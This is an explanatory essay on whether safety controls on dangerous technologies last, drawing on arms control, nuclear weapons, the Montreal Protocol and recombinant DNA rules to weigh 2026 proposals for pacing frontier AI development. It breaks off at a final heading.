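# Do safety controls on dangerous technologies last? The record from firearms and artillery to nuclear weapons, and what it says about AI

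## What a safety control is and how one can fail

A safety control is any rule, treaty, monopoly, device or working practice meant to limit the harm a technology can do. Examples include gun licences, treaties against poison gas, coded locks on nuclear warheads and pilots' pre-take-off checklists. Some controls have lasted for generations, while others collapsed in the first war that tested them. Arms control scholars have long asked whether such controls tend to last, and in 2026 the question became a practical one for artificial intelligence (AI).

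In July of that year, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Washington think tank IFP. Two months later Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers, including his own company, to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then shared limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. The last step would depend on verification, the means of checking whether parties to an agreement comply. The heads of the rival companies OpenAI and xAI agreed with the call, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?* reported that President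 Trump rejected it and that China's state-run *Global Times* likened it to a Cold War playbook.

People on both sides of this argument appeal to history. PJ Media's *Free AI* (2026) asks whether slowing an industry by coordination and regulation has ever worked, and answers, "I don't think so." A paper from the American defence think tank NIPP (2026) predicts that China will agree to rules on AI and then cheat, as Germany did under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union did in nuclear arms control. On the other side, Thierry (2026), in a Bluesky thread, lists technologies that societies have stopped or reduced to a niche, including human cloning and blinding lasers. The most common comparison is with nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) finds it throughout government rhetoric, policy debate and the press, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*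 (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI.

Examples traded in this way do not really refute one another, because they can involve different kinds of control. The Versailles Treaty limited the army of one defeated country, while the rules against human cloning bind laboratories and clinics. To compare such cases, we need to know what kind of control each was and how it ended, if it did.

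### Bill Joy's essay

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early and famous appeal to this history in his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Joy feared that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) could lead to human extinction. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning giving up the most dangerous lines of development and the research that leads to them. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, on a far larger scale, and a code of conduct under which scientists would refuse such work. Virginia Postrel quoted the proposal at length in *Joy, to the World*, a hostile review in *Reason*.

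Joy concluded from the American decision to give up biological weapons that a state could renounce a whole class of weapon. He saw the atomic bomb and the arms race that followed as a warning, and he looked back with regret on the post-war idea of giving the United Nations a monopoly over nuclear research. But he thought the new technologies would be harder to control than the bomb. A bomb-maker needs uranium or plutonium, which somebody has to mine and refine. For genetics and nanotechnology, Joy wrote, "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, he told Walker that a self-replicating organism or machine could spread like influenza, so the damage might far exceed the act that began it. He also said that nuclear power had caused few accidents partly because its operators had managed it very carefully, and he doubted that people could manage a technology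 open to almost everybody as carefully.

Postrel replied that if, as Joy assumed, anyone with the right knowledge could build these things, inspectors would have to watch every garage and basement on Earth. She added that Stalin would never have accepted a United Nations monopoly, and that countries such as China and India would pursue nanotechnology for the wealth it promised, whatever a treaty required. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) also replied, arguing in *Promise + Peril* that the developments were inevitable and recommending ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment.

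All three could accept that some arms control had worked. They disagreed about whether the conditions that made it work, above all a scarce material that inspectors can find and count, would still exist for the next technology. Several recent proposals for AI would use advanced computer chips as a substitute for that material. Hatz notes that supporters of these proposals treat chips much as nuclear inspectors treat fissile material.

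### Six kinds of control

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, sort agreements between states by the stage at which they act. Some block access to the underlying technology, some forbid making or storing the weapon, some cap its numbers and some govern its use in war. Once domestic law and engineering come in alongside treaties, six kinds of control cover most of the ground:

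- Limits on who may own a thing. Japan's gun controls keep firearms from most civilians.
- State monopoly. Governments alone hold nuclear warheads, and no private person may.
- Bans on use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids poison gas in war.
- Limits on numbers. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped fleets of capital ships, the largest warships of the time.
- Limits on spread. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty aims to keep more states from acquiring nuclear weapons.
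- Engineering and operating safeguards. Coded locks stop people without authority from setting off a nuclear weapon.

Many controls combine these. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions forbid production and stockpiling as well as use. According to *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, shared safety technologies accompanied the diplomatic protocols during the Cold War and made accidental or unauthorised use less likely.

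The kind of control also determines when it is tested. A cap on warships is tested every year, and rivals can watch each other's shipyards for violations. A ban on using a weapon is really tested only when a country at war has the weapon and a reason to use it. Fifty years without a violation are therefore weak evidence that such a ban works if no country that had the weapon fought a serious war in that time.

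### Five ways a control can end

Some proposed controls never take effect. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which states would have surrendered dangerous nuclear work and the raw materials for it to an international body. The Soviet Union refused. One study in Hatz's review concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The plan's failure is evidence about how hard a control is to set up. It cannot show how long one lasts, because the control never existed, though people often cite it as proof that controls on powerful technology fail.

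Other controls fail in war. In the early twentieth century, states agreed to limits on submarine warfare and on the bombing of cities. According to Scharre and Lamberth, states held back at first, then extended their attacks to forbidden targets once they found how hard the rules were to follow in combat. Because the difficulty came from the weapons themselves, more goodwill at the start might not have saved these rules.

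A control can also expire, or a party can withdraw from it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles. The United States withdrew in 2002, but the treaty may have been useful for the thirty years before that.

A control is circumvented when it stays in force but a new product, route or method makes it matter less. In 1899 delegates at The Hague banned projectiles filled with poison gas but not gas released from canisters. Germany used that gap in its early gas attacks of the First World War. Armies also fired gas shells, which the ban did cover, so the same rule was both circumvented and openly broken in one war. Anyone counting failures has to decide whether to record this as one failure or two.

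Finally, a control can weaken inside the organisation that runs it. Staff skip a check, nothing goes wrong, and skipping it becomes routine. Sociologists call this the normalisation of deviance. Commercial pressure can have a similar effect. Homeland Security Newswire cites Boeing, whose race to catch up with Airbus led it to hide the limitations of its 737 Max airliner, and people died as a result. Concealment is worse than carelessness, but with either one the written rules can look intact from outside until there is an accident.

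Only some of these endings count as erosion, which is the gradual weakening of a control that once worked, through exceptions, non-enforcement, withdrawal or habit. The Baruch Plan did not erode, because it was never adopted, and a ban that armies ignore in the first month of a war fails too suddenly to count as erosion.

### Lasting and reducing harm

How long people obeyed a control is a different question from how much harm it prevented, and a control can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A ban on a weapon that nobody wants may last forever without saving anyone. Scharre and Lamberth observe that most successful bans cover weapons that were not especially effective, and that bans on placing weapons on the Moon or in Antarctica succeeded where the military value was low. They also hold that a partly successful agreement can still spare civilians and soldiers. *Security Governance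 Challenge of Emerging Technology* similarly describes the conventions on chemical and biological weapons as important even when states violate them.

Suppose that states ban a weapon, and that over the next fifty years two of them use it anyway, killing 5,000 people each time. Suppose also that one side had the weapon in twenty wars during those years. Judged by how long it lasted, the ban failed at the first violation. How much harm it prevented depends on how many of those wars would have involved the weapon's use if there had been no ban.

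| Uses without the ban | Uses with the ban | Uses prevented | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 18 | 90,000 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Every row has the same visible record of two violations in fifty years, but the ban stopped nine uses in ten in the top row and none in the bottom row. It would be wrong to call the ban in the top row a failure. The number of lives saved also depends on what armies used instead. If they replaced the banned weapon with another that killed 3,000 people in each war, the ban in the top row saved 2,000 lives per war, or 36,000 in all.

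Nobody can observe how often a weapon would have been used without a ban, so historians have to estimate it. They can look at similar weapons that no rule covered, at the years before the rule, or at forecasts from the time. Each method can go wrong. Thierry compares today's nine nuclear-armed states with President Kennedy's warning in 1963 that there could be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The gap measures the effect of controls only if Kennedy's forecast was sound and the states that did not build nuclear weapons held back because of the controls. Fear of retaliation can produce the same restraint as law. Scharre and Lamberth write that Hitler held back from bombing British cities early in the Second World War because he expected Britain to reply in kind, not because of legal prohibitions.

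A control can make matters worse. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which spending on safety raises the danger, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. A large reduction in harm may also be too small, because the number of failures that is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does. If each use in the invented example killed 50 million people, a ban that stopped eighteen uses out of twenty would have prevented 900 million deaths, but 100 million people would still have died.

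### Controlling a technology and never building it

Joy wanted to stop anyone from building intelligent robots, not to regulate them once they existed. That is a form of restraint, a decision not to develop, deploy or use a technology that someone had reason to want, and evidence about it differs from evidence about controls on things already in use. A weapon in service has trained crews, budgets and officers who will defend it. Scharre and Lamberth count the absence of such advocates as an advantage of banning a weapon early. But states hesitate to give up a weapon whose value they do not yet know, and they may not grasp its horror until someone uses it. The people who draft the rules also guess wrongly about how the weapon will develop, as the delegates did with gas canisters.

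A long list of machines that were never built therefore cannot show that controls on existing machines will hold. Nor do the broken limits on submarines prove that states never forgo an invention. Current proposals for AI are mostly about controlling what exists, and Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting technical progress. But he also writes that AI systems building their own successors should be pursued very carefully, "if at all", and those last words leave room for restraint in Joy's sense.

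### Three views of the record

Writers on this history fall roughly into three camps. Some hold that controls wear away because knowledge spreads, equipment gets cheaper, and rivals punish whoever holds back, so a control brings delay at best. Kurzweil's reply to Joy was an early version of this view. Others hold that societies have often declined to build or use dangerous things and have kept control of many that they did build, and that people overlook these cases because a disaster that did not happen is hard to remember. A third group, including Scharre and Lamberth, thinks the answer depends on how useful the technology is, how much people abhor it, how clearly a rule can describe it, how many parties must agree, and how easily they can check on one another. If controls simply wear away, the surviving ones should be recent or cover things of little value. If societies are good at holding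 back, there should be old controls on things that states badly wanted. If the outcome depends on the technology, the controls that lasted should share features that the failures lacked.

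## The view that controls wear away

Suleyman and Bhaskar's *The Coming Wave* (2023) argues that almost every important technology follows a "single, seemingly immutable law": it gets cheaper and easier to use, and then it spreads. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI. The book's first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and a later one "Containment Must Be Possible". Containment here means the ability to monitor, curtail, control and perhaps even close down a technology. In Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), Suleyman agreed with an interviewer that the book argues for containment while also holding that it is, to some extent, impossible.

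*Containment for AI* (Suleyman, 2024) gives figures for how quickly technologies have spread. In the 1440s Johannes Gutenberg had the only printing press in Europe, and fifty years later there were about 1,000. Carl Benz invented the first practical car in 1885 and had sold only 69 cars eight years later. A little over a century after that, the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines. Suleyman calls nuclear weapons "a very partial and uneasy exception". No country has used one in war since 1945, and arsenals are well below their 1980s peak. But thousands of warheads remain deployed, more states keep trying to build them, and there have been many accidents and close calls.

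Quillette's *The Innovation Trap* (March 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that competition rewards invention, inventions spread, anything powerful can do harm as well as good, and nobody can recall a technology after its release. It describes these as parts of one cycle, in which faster invention leads to faster spread and so to more misuse.

The most extreme version comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in the same order whatever anyone chooses, so bans "only delay the inevitable". If one inventor refuses, they reason, another will soon do the work, and they point to inventions that two people made independently. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886,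 and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

People who share this view draw opposite conclusions from it. Barnett and his co-authors want to speed up AI development, and their essay ends with a recruitment notice. Suleyman wants to attempt containment anyway, and told The National (2025) that developers should have to show they can "provably contain" future systems.

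### Rivalry

Suleyman attributes the failure of controls mainly to competition between states. Every government wants both to regulate dangerous technology and to lead in it, and he writes in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (Suleyman, 2023) that "Advantage and control point in opposing directions." A simple game shows why. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to build a new weapon without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented and give each country's benefit, with A's first.

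| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A builds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If countries A and B both hold back, they save the money and neither is in danger. If both build, they pay for the weapon and neither gets ahead. A country that builds alone can dominate the other. If B holds back, A gets 5 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Building is better for A whatever B does, and B can reason the same way, so both build and get 1 each when they could have had 3.

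The result can change if the countries play every year with no fixed end. Suppose each values next year's benefit at 90% of this year's, and each holds back until it catches the other building, then builds every year after that. If both hold back for ever, each gets 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, a total of 30. A country that cheats gets 5 a year until its rival notices, and 1 a year after that.

| Years before the rival notices | Value of cheating | Value of holding back |
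|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 30 |
| 6 | 28.7 | 30 |
| 7 | 30.9 | 30 |

With these numbers, restraint is the better choice as long as a rival would notice cheating within six years. That would no longer hold if the first to build gained a permanent lead, because 5 a year for ever is worth 50 and the loser could do nothing about it. An article in War on the Rocks raises the possibility that AI could give such a lead.

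*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a fuller model, in which one state can arm in secret and the other can respond by arming or attacking. It also finds that a deal holds if the chance of detection is high enough compared with the gain from cheating. But its result for fast-moving weapons is more hopeful. With perfect monitoring, a deal is possible even if one side could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly, because the slower side would see the arming at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed.

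Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is difficult because inspections can reveal too much about a state's military. They test this theory on Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War, three cases whose arms races together account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The great powers did limit capital ships, which spies could count. Coe and Vaynman expect arms control to be harder for weapons that resemble civilian goods. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe add that states do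 not want to limit valuable civilian uses.

Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that America's adversaries ignore treaties that become inconvenient, while the United States obeys them strictly. In the foreword, Keith Payne adopts the strategist Colin Gray's claim that arms control "must fail" between hostile states. On this view, states arm because of political quarrels, so they can agree on limits only after the quarrels have eased and the limits matter less.

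The two accounts conflict here. Coe and Vaynman hold that hostile intentions do not matter if monitoring is good enough. The naval limits are some evidence for this, since the governments that agreed to them could not agree on limits for armies or air forces. Dodge writes that the United States stopped nuclear testing in the 1990s and has kept to a test-ban treaty that its Senate rejected, although its rivals have active testing programmes. Dodge considers this a mistake, but it is also hard to reconcile with the idea that whoever holds back loses, since one rival has held back for about thirty years.

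### Falling costs, new uses, lobbying and memory

Falling costs would weaken controls even if no two states were rivals, because more people could own the technology. Suppose a control works so well that only one owner in a thousand breaks it each year. If nine governments own the technology, there will be a violation about once in 110 years. If a million people own it, there will be 1,000 violations a year, even though the rule and its enforcement are just as good.

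Suleyman and Bhaskar describe a seminar at which a professor warned about machines that make DNA to order, cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fit on a bench in a garage. The professor thought a single person probably already had "the capacity to kill a billion people." But Suleyman notes that fighter jets have not become cheap the way transistors have, and he expects cheap, general-purpose technologies to be the hardest to contain.

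The chance that a control will fail also grows with time. In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman writes that people would have to contain a self-improving AI "constantly, in perpetuity". A control with a constant 1% chance of failing each year has a 63% chance of failing within a century, though people may reduce the yearly risk by strengthening the control after a scare.

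Inventors also lose control over what others do with their work. Suleyman (2025), in *From the Page*, an extract from the book, gives several examples. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified that most buyers wanted it for music. Alfred Nobel intended his explosives only for mining and railway building. The makers of refrigerators did not know that their coolants, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), would damage the ozone layer. But governments later banned CFCs, partly because cheaper and safer substitutes existed, as Suleyman says elsewhere. Society as a whole thus regained the control that the makers had lost, which contradicts Quillette's claim that nobody can take back a technology after its release.

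Lobbying could weaken a control because the control burdens a few makers and users, who have good reason to organise, while its benefits are spread thinly over everybody else. A technology also gains more defenders as it becomes more common. Holders of this view offer weak evidence for it. Suleyman reports a complaint that big technology companies helped draft the European Union's AI Act and watered it down, but does not say whether it is true. He spent years trying to bring outside oversight to DeepMind and its owner, Google, and told 80,000 Hours, in *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, that "power doesn't want that." But the ethics board he helped set up collapsed within a week because activists objected to one of its nine members, the conservative president of the Heritage Foundation, and others resigned. Lobbyists can also push for controls. France once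 banned machine-made cotton cloth because it hurt people who worked at home.

Fading memory is another plausible mechanism. A disaster creates support for a rule, but people later forget what the rule was for while they still live with its burdens. Something like this happens inside organisations as part of the normalisation of deviance. Between states, however, it is not clear that there was much support to lose. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger doubts that Cold War false alarms made governments substantially more open to arms control. Suleyman describes a related problem, which he calls pessimism aversion. The audience at the DNA seminar had no disaster to forget, but they did not want to believe the warning and insisted that somebody must have safeguards in place.

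### What the view predicts

In *The Futility of Prohibition*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly looked for official bans on technologies by nations, religions or whole cultures over the past 1,000 years and found about 40. Few lasted more than a century, and the bans grew shorter as technology changed faster. "Prohibitions are in effect postponements," Kelly concluded, while admitting that it is much harder to tell how well the bans worked while they lasted.

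The shortening may come partly from the method, because Kelly's chart leaves out bans that are still in force. Suppose societies imposed three bans in 1700 and three in 1950, and in each group, one ban lasts 20 years, one 100 years and one 200 years. A chart drawn today would include all three bans from 1700, which lasted 107 years on average, but only the 20-year ban from 1950. The later bans would seem to last about a fifth as long as the earlier ones, even though both groups have the same durations.

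If controls wear away, they should weaken as a technology gets cheaper and more useful. Treaties should fail when relations between the parties get worse, which is when people most need them. Agreements should last longer where cheating is easy to see. Barnett and his co-authors also predict that efforts to prevent the development of a technology will fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They accept that governments may still delay the technology or regulate its use. It would be evidence against the view if enemies obeyed a treaty during a war even though breaking it would have helped them.

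These tests need a time limit, because without one, someone can call any control that still holds a delay. Barnett and colleagues attribute the limits on nuclear power to substitutes such as coal and gas. They set aside human cloning because it would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage, and only one generation has passed since it became feasible. Both explanations may be right, but people have been sure about cloning before. Karpf, in *The myth of technological inevitability*, recalls that between 1997 and 2002 *Wired* regularly told readers that human cloning was the future and they should get used to it. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that the argument also takes humanity's present ability to coordinate as fixed, when it could improve.

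### Spread and harm

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that when a technology spreads, control over its harms is lost. The number of engines in the world is a poor guide to how dangerous each one is. Suleyman and Bhaskar acknowledge that fewer planes crash than before and that cars are cleaner and safer. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), Suleyman even gives "unbelievably safe" aircraft as an example of successful containment, and credits "an extremely strict licensing regime". Aircraft spread around the world as they became safer. Suleyman also writes that the purpose of containment is to keep a technology safe, not to stop it. By that definition, his history of printing presses and engines is mostly irrelevant to whether containment works.

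Several of the failed controls that these writers cite had little to do with safety. Barnett and his co-authors mention Catholic monarchies that licensed and censored printers but could not stop the growth of Protestantism, and Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated. These cases are good evidence that it is hard to keep a useful technology from spreading, but they are not evidence about whether a rule that makes the technology safer will last.

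Even so, total harm can rise while each use becomes safer. If cars became ten times safer per mile and people drove fifty times as far, five times as many people would die. Quillette points out that cars still kill tens of thousands of people a year despite safety regulation. Suleyman responds to the example of cars and planes by arguing that regulators prepare for things they can anticipate, and that regulation does not stop determined criminals or remove the strategic reasons for building something.

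That answer is much stronger for some technologies than for others. Aviation regulators can study each crash and change the rules before the next one. This works because a single crash kills at most a few thousand people. If one use of a weapon could kill millions, regulators may have no chance to learn by trial and error. Every new owner adds to the danger, even if most are careful, so limiting the harm from such weapons depends largely on limiting their spread.

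Nuclear weapons are the obvious case, but writers disagree about what the number of nuclear-armed states means. Quillette cites the existence of nine as evidence that the bomb spread despite treaties. An article from the University of Michigan School of Information calls it "an impressive feat" that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has kept an 80-year-old technology to eight or nine countries. As with Kennedy's forecast, the number alone cannot show how much the treaty achieved.

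## The view that societies often hold back and keep control

Writers who think that societies can hold back often begin with technologies that nobody built. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material over an enemy. Governments also dropped plans for nuclear-powered aircraft because of the risks and the cost.

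In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas collects technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many people at the time thought them inevitable. For example, states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered, and a Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. The full list has about 160 candidates, and Maas cautions that many need much more analysis.

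Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is. They remember new weapons and broken treaties but tend to forget machines that were never built. People who come across an abandoned project tend to assume that it could never have worked, because otherwise its sponsors would have raced to build it. Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect from self-interest alone.

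The list has two weaknesses. First, it mixes very different causes, and Maas finds only a few cases in which people held back out of real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure. For example, English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, not because they decided to hold back. Maas also credits treaties with ending American weather control in the Vietnam era, but the United States stopped seeding clouds over Vietnam in 1972, five years before states signed the treaty against it. Second, the list doesn't show how many dangerous technologies people were seriously tempted by in total. Its 160 cases of restraint would be more than half of 300 such technologies, but only 1.6% of 10,000.

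### Three resisted temptations

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applies a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It counts a case as a resisted temptation only if somebody could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect them. This excludes a government that gives up a bomb for fear of retaliation and a company that drops a product because it would lose money. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases for the project in 2023.

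The first is geoengineering by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. In *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023), Heninger estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Before 2006 scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers a year on it. Then Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an article on it, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. But most climate scientists still opposed the idea, and funding agencies rarely paid for research. Researchers tried to run two outdoor experiments between 2010 and March 2023, but neither took place. Governments would not start a full programme without such experiments, so opponents could prevent one by blocking small tests.

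Only some countries have held back from nuclear power. France gets about 70% of its electricity from it. Italy held a referendum in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011. Germany decided to phase out nuclear power after the Fukushima accident that year and closed its last reactors in April 2023. No law forbade new plants in the United States, but safety rules grew stricter and sometimes changed during construction. According to *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023), American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

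To estimate what the United States gave up, Heninger assumes that a fifth of its electricity, 800 terawatt-hours a year, could have come from nuclear plants instead of coal. With better regulation, nuclear power might have cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, saving $16 billion a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power causes 0.03, so the switch would also have prevented about 20,000 deaths a year. The benefits would have been much smaller if nuclear power had replaced natural gas. Gas causes about 3 deaths per terawatt-hour and costs roughly what Heninger thinks nuclear power could have cost, so the financial saving nearly disappears and the number of lives saved falls to about 2,000 a year.

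The third case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. After scandals over unethical experiments, Congress passed a law in 1974 that created institutional review boards, committees that must approve research on people. These boards have approved dozens of challenge trials, so the restraint was partial. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people volunteered for challenge trials, but the first one began only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that earlier trials could have brought vaccines two months sooner, which would have saved the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives, or 20,000 lives by a second method.

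Both figures assume that researchers could have finished their preparations by July 2020. But Heninger also writes that preparation usually takes 12 to 18 months and always at least eight. Eight months from March 2020 would have been November, when the ordinary trials were already producing results. Unless laboratories had prepared before the pandemic or skipped steps that protect volunteers, the ban on faster trials may have done very little harm.

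### The ozone layer

AI Impacts lists CFCs as a plausible case that it has not investigated. They are a better test than the other three in one respect, because they were already in use worldwide when governments decided to get rid of them. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol sprays and foams. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole in the ozone layer was opening over Antarctica every spring.

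Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. At first it only required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund helped them pay for the change. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so that no country could profit by staying out. Every country eventually ratified the protocol.

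By November 2026 the members had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The latest full scientific assessment, from 2022, projects that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, as the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

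The size of the ozone hole in a single year can be misleading. The 2025 hole was among the smallest since 1992, and the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes the change to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates cold Antarctic air. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates in the article that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. That understates the treaty's effect, because without it the chemicals would have peaked later and at a higher level. In a 2009 simulation by Newman and colleagues, CFC production kept growing by 3% a year and two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

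The treaty has had violations and gaps. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards. Atmospheric chemists can detect cheating from air samples taken in another country, which helps to explain why the treaty has been easier to enforce than arms control. The arms inspectors Coe and Vaynman describe have to enter military sites, where they may learn too much.

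A legal exemption may now do more damage than that violation. The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting substances used as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. Its drafters assumed that only 0.5% of this material would escape and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) re-examined that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), they found that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% now escapes. Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would be if feedstock use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5% escaped. Reimann and colleagues expect this to delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. Without the delay, their recovery date would be about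 2066, while the official date for most of the world is 2040. They evidently measure recovery differently, so the length of the delay is easier to compare than the date.

Members could close the exemption, as they have closed others, but they might not agree to do so. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, they approved $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029 but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. They also faced a persistent gap between countries' reported emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, and the amounts that scientists observe in the air.

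### Recombinant DNA

The other famous civil case began with a voluntary pause by scientists. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. Some worried about putting genes from cancer-causing viruses into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would join the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

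The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not easily survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would remain off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment. Laboratories that broke the rules could lose their federal funding.

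NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments needed no advance approval. This looks like erosion if one compares only the rules of 1976 and 1982. The control weakened within six years, while researchers complained about the burden and companies hoped to make money from the technology. Many scientists also lobbied against bills in Congress to turn the guidelines into law.

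But the evidence about the danger had changed too. At a meeting in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then tested one of the original fears directly. They put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. Such experiments matter because a good safety record alone would have been weak evidence. If 100,000 experiments cause no accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at the usual 95% level of confidence, which would mean about 30 accidents a year if scientists ran a million experiments annually.

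NIH also loosened the rules selectively. It kept special review for experiments with potent toxins and for some that spread drug resistance. It replaced its ban on releasing modified organisms with case-by-case review, and the first authorised release of modified bacteria in the United States did not take place until 1987. A laboratory that skips its checks because nothing has gone wrong does not usually test the hazard first or keep the strictest checks. On this evidence, NIH loosened the rules mostly because it had learned more about the risks, although commercial and professional pressure probably made it move faster.

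The rules did have a gap, because they did not cover synthetic DNA. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to work with the human insulin gene had to travel to a high-security laboratory in England. Its competitors at the young company Genentech and their partners built the gene from chemicals instead, so they could work in ordinary laboratories, and they succeeded first. This circumvention did no known harm, because insulin was not dangerous to make, but the same gap could have been serious with a deadly toxin.

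### Why people hold back

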